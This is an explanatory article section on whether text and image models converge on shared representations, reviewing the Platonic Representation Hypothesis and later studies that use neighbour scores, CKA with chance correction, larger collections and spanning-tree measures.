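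Some of the negative correlation may come from mixing the two kinds of vector, since image vectors had both higher accuracy and lower agreement. Schwalbe and colleagues compared whole models and found that accuracy was a poor predictor of agreement. Still, a trade-off between the two would not be surprising, because classification requires a model to keep classes apart but not to keep related classes close together. In the extreme case of neural collapse, all classes are equally far apart, leaving no hierarchy. A model may also group classes by a visible feature that people would ignore, as in one hierarchy built from SigLIP's image vectors, which put birds with deer.

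## Do text and image models arrive at the same arrangement of the world?

Separately trained text and image models group things into similar broad categories, but their finer similarities match much less. An influential hypothesis predicts that large models converge on one arrangement of the world whatever kind of data they learn from. That would be a general reason to expect findings about text representations to hold for images, but the evidence so far supports only a weak form of convergence. Even if two models placed exactly the same items close together, they could still differ in intrinsic dimension and anisotropy.

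### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like two shadows of the same events, so models that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations.

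"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect larger models to have more similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to reach it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which reduces the options further.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world of separate events, where each event has exactly one picture and one description. The model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. It does this best when the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant,

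log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If a and b each have a probability of 5 per cent and occur together 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. Because pictures and descriptions match one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the dot products that the two models learn.

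Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Colours fit the theory better. The researchers calculated an arrangement of colours from how often pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs. This roughly matched the arrangement of colour words in two language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

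### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues passed 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision transformers and their captions through language models, then compared the models using a mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each image-caption pair, they listed the k images closest to its image and the k captions closest to its caption. The score is the share of images on the first list whose captions are on the second, averaged over all pairs.

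Suppose k is 10 and one pair is a photo of a lighthouse and its caption. If two of the ten images nearest the photo have captions among the ten nearest the lighthouse caption, the lighthouse scores 0.2. If the models were unrelated, each of the ten images would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of its caption being among those ten. With n pairs, the score expected by chance is therefore k/(n − 1), or just under 0.01 here.

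The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the models shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They put more weight on the finding that agreement was higher for language models that predicted text better and for better image models. CLIP's image encoders, which had learned from captions, scored higher than the other image models, but their scores fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

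Several choices affect what these scores mean. Huh and colleagues used the class token for images but averaged the tokens of each caption, because the last token showed no strong agreement. They also capped extreme values in the vectors, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and reported the highest score.

### How unrelated models can look alike

Researchers also compare whole clouds, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This checks whether items with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. If X and Y are the two models' tables of vectors, with one row per item and the average subtracted, then

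CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA increases with the number of coordinates in the vectors, even when the models have nothing in common. Each entry of XᵀY compares one coordinate of X with one coordinate of Y. Chance produces small positive and negative entries, but CKA sums their squares, which can't cancel. With d coordinates and n items, the chance level is of order d/n.

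For n items with d coordinates each, the chance level is about d/(n + d) if all the coordinates vary equally and independently. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with the number of coordinates. The chance level of the neighbour score does not depend on the number of coordinates.

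Reporting the best pair of layers inflates both kinds of score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more opportunities to score highly by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each image gets a random one. They recompute the score for every pair of layers, take the highest, and repeat this hundreds of times. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. A real score s becomes

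(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2, whereas a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would hardly change, at 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and an image model, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. The correlation between similarity and the language model's strength fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for the neighbour score with k = 10. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

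The correction removed most of CKA's trend, which counts against the claim that global similarity between text and image models grows with model strength. But all 204 combinations were still more alike than chance by both global and local measures.

### What happens in a larger collection

In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pairs in collections of up to 15 million. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. In a large collection, the image model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that mentions the same make of car.

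When k was always 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed about the same. Both results can occur if the two models match only in how they group items into broad categories. Suppose there are ten equally common categories, and in both models every item's neighbours come from its own category but are otherwise unrelated. In a collection of 1,024, each category has about 102 items, so two lists of ten neighbours will have about one item in common, for a score of 0.10. In a collection of 15 million, each category has 1.5 million items, so the score for lists of ten is practically zero. But if k is 1 per cent of the collection, each list covers a tenth of the category, so the score is 0.10 at any size.

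The original score is thus close to what we would expect from models that share only broad categories. The score of 0.008 in the largest collection is still far above chance, but most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicate images they had failed to filter out.

Models of the same modality continued to agree as the collection grew to a million. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45, so adding candidates doesn't by itself make the score collapse. But two image models receive exactly the same picture, while a caption leaves out much of what the picture shows, which could explain why the score between text and image models drops. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having an AI model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. The scores were higher, but they still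 fell as the collection grew.

They also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with image models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. Among recent models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when strength was measured by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, but the trend partly continued when it was measured by text prediction or common-sense questions. All the image models were versions of DINOv2, so the test does not show what would happen if language and image models both improved.

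### Which structure do the models share?

To separate broad from fine structure, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with detailed descriptions. For each model, they ranked all pairs of photographs or descriptions by the distance between their representations, then correlated the rankings across models. The correlation between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions in which each model's representations varied most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Including the smaller directions barely lowered the correlation between two image models or two language models. Those directions therefore contain structure that models of one modality share with each other but not with models of the other.

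One of their results fits this account less well. Within single ImageNet classes, text and image models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as image models agreed with one another, but across all the photographs they agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much. If the two modalities differed most in their finest distinctions, we would expect the lower figure within classes.

Koepke and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' local result reflects coarse structure. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, and agreement holds steady in much larger collections when the neighbourhood is kept at that proportion. On this view, CKA and the neighbour score detect the same broad categories.

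Gröger and colleagues don't address this objection in their paper. They report that the trend with model strength was clearest for ten neighbours and flattened for 100, which suggests that the shorter lists capture something the longer ones don't. But ten was the smallest number they tried, so this can't show agreement at the finer scale that Koepke and colleagues tested.

The short Wikipedia captions may also have made global agreement look lower than it is. Koepke and colleagues found that lengthening the AI-written descriptions of the same 1,024 images raised the corrected CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little further gain beyond about 250 words. The original captions gave lower values than even the shortest descriptions.

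### Neighbours or distances?

CKA and the neighbour score differ in two respects. CKA covers all the items and depends on how similar they are, while the neighbour score covers only nearby items and ignores how close they are. Either difference could explain why the correction affected CKA so much more. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two differences.

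The researchers wanted a measure that covers the whole cloud but ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. A cloud of 1,024 points needs 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the correction for chance, all 204 combinations of models scored significantly on both the tree and the neighbour measure, and both scores generally rose with model size. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

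The tree is probably not a global measure, though. When all distances differ, it includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the 0.968 rank correlation between the two scores therefore comes from how the tree is constructed.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They put the two models' distances on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight of

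exp( −|log(a/b)| / τ )

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models and τ, which here has nothing to do with the chance threshold, sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. As τ decreased, both scores fell at similar rates. Scores must fall under a stricter rule, but the trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence that models are not converging on distances.

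At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, lengths have to match to within about a hundredth of a per cent to count for much. The neighbour score was still significant for 89.7 per cent of the combinations, compared with 40.2 per cent for the tree. The neighbour score draws on 10,240 listed neighbours and the tree on only 1,023 links, so faint agreement is easier to detect among neighbours, which could explain part of the gap. The main experiment used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

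### Would a shared arrangement mean a shared geometry?

The neighbour score depends on which items are close to each other. Intrinsic dimension and average cosine describe the shape and position of a cloud of points, regardless of which item each point represents. Two models that match on the neighbour score therefore may not match on the other two measures, and vice versa.

If we copy the cloud of 1,024 photographs and assign its points to the photographs at random, the copy has the same intrinsic dimension, clumps and average cosine, but its neighbour score with the original is about 0.01. Similarly, an image model could group items into ten clumps by lighting while a language model groups them into ten by subject. Their clouds could have the same shape even though the groupings are unrelated.

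Suppose one cloud consists of points scattered at random along a straight line. In a second cloud, the distance between any two items is the square root of their distance in the first. (Such a cloud always exists in a space with enough dimensions.) Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the distances, so every item keeps the same neighbours and the score is 1. But neighbours at distances of 4 and 9 are now at 2 and 3, so the ratio of the distances falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and its logarithm halves. This happens at every point, so the TwoNN estimate doubles from about 1 to about 2. With tenth roots, it would be about 10.

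Anisotropy can also differ between models, because adding the same offset to every vector can put them all in a narrow cone without changing any item's nearest neighbours by distance.

If distances in text and image models converged completely, we could draw much stronger conclusions. In the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, the two models' dot products differ only by an added constant. The constant cancels out of the distances, so the models' final vectors would have the same intrinsic dimension and the same clusters. It doesn't cancel out of the cosines, so even under this proof, one model's vectors could lie in a narrow cone while the other's don't.

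Based on the convergence researchers have found, if a language model separates captions about animals from captions about vehicles, an image model probably separates the pictures too. We can't infer that the two models will agree on which animals are most alike, or that their clouds of representations will have the same dimension.

Convergence also wouldn't settle what the vectors represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different modalities align, but rejects the Platonic explanation. The idealised proof for that explanation treats the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper objects that a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that statistical agreement alone can't determine what a representation is about.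 For example, two models might group the same pictures together, but this wouldn't show whether the group stands for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog.

Researchers report the neighbour score only for the best-matching pair of layers, so a high score doesn't show whether intrinsic dimension rises and falls at the same depths in both models, or whether their middle layers are equally useful. Most dimension curves for language models come from last tokens, for which Huh and colleagues found no strong agreement with images. Researchers also cap extreme values before the comparison, which weakens any massive activations, so two models can score highly even if only one of them has any.
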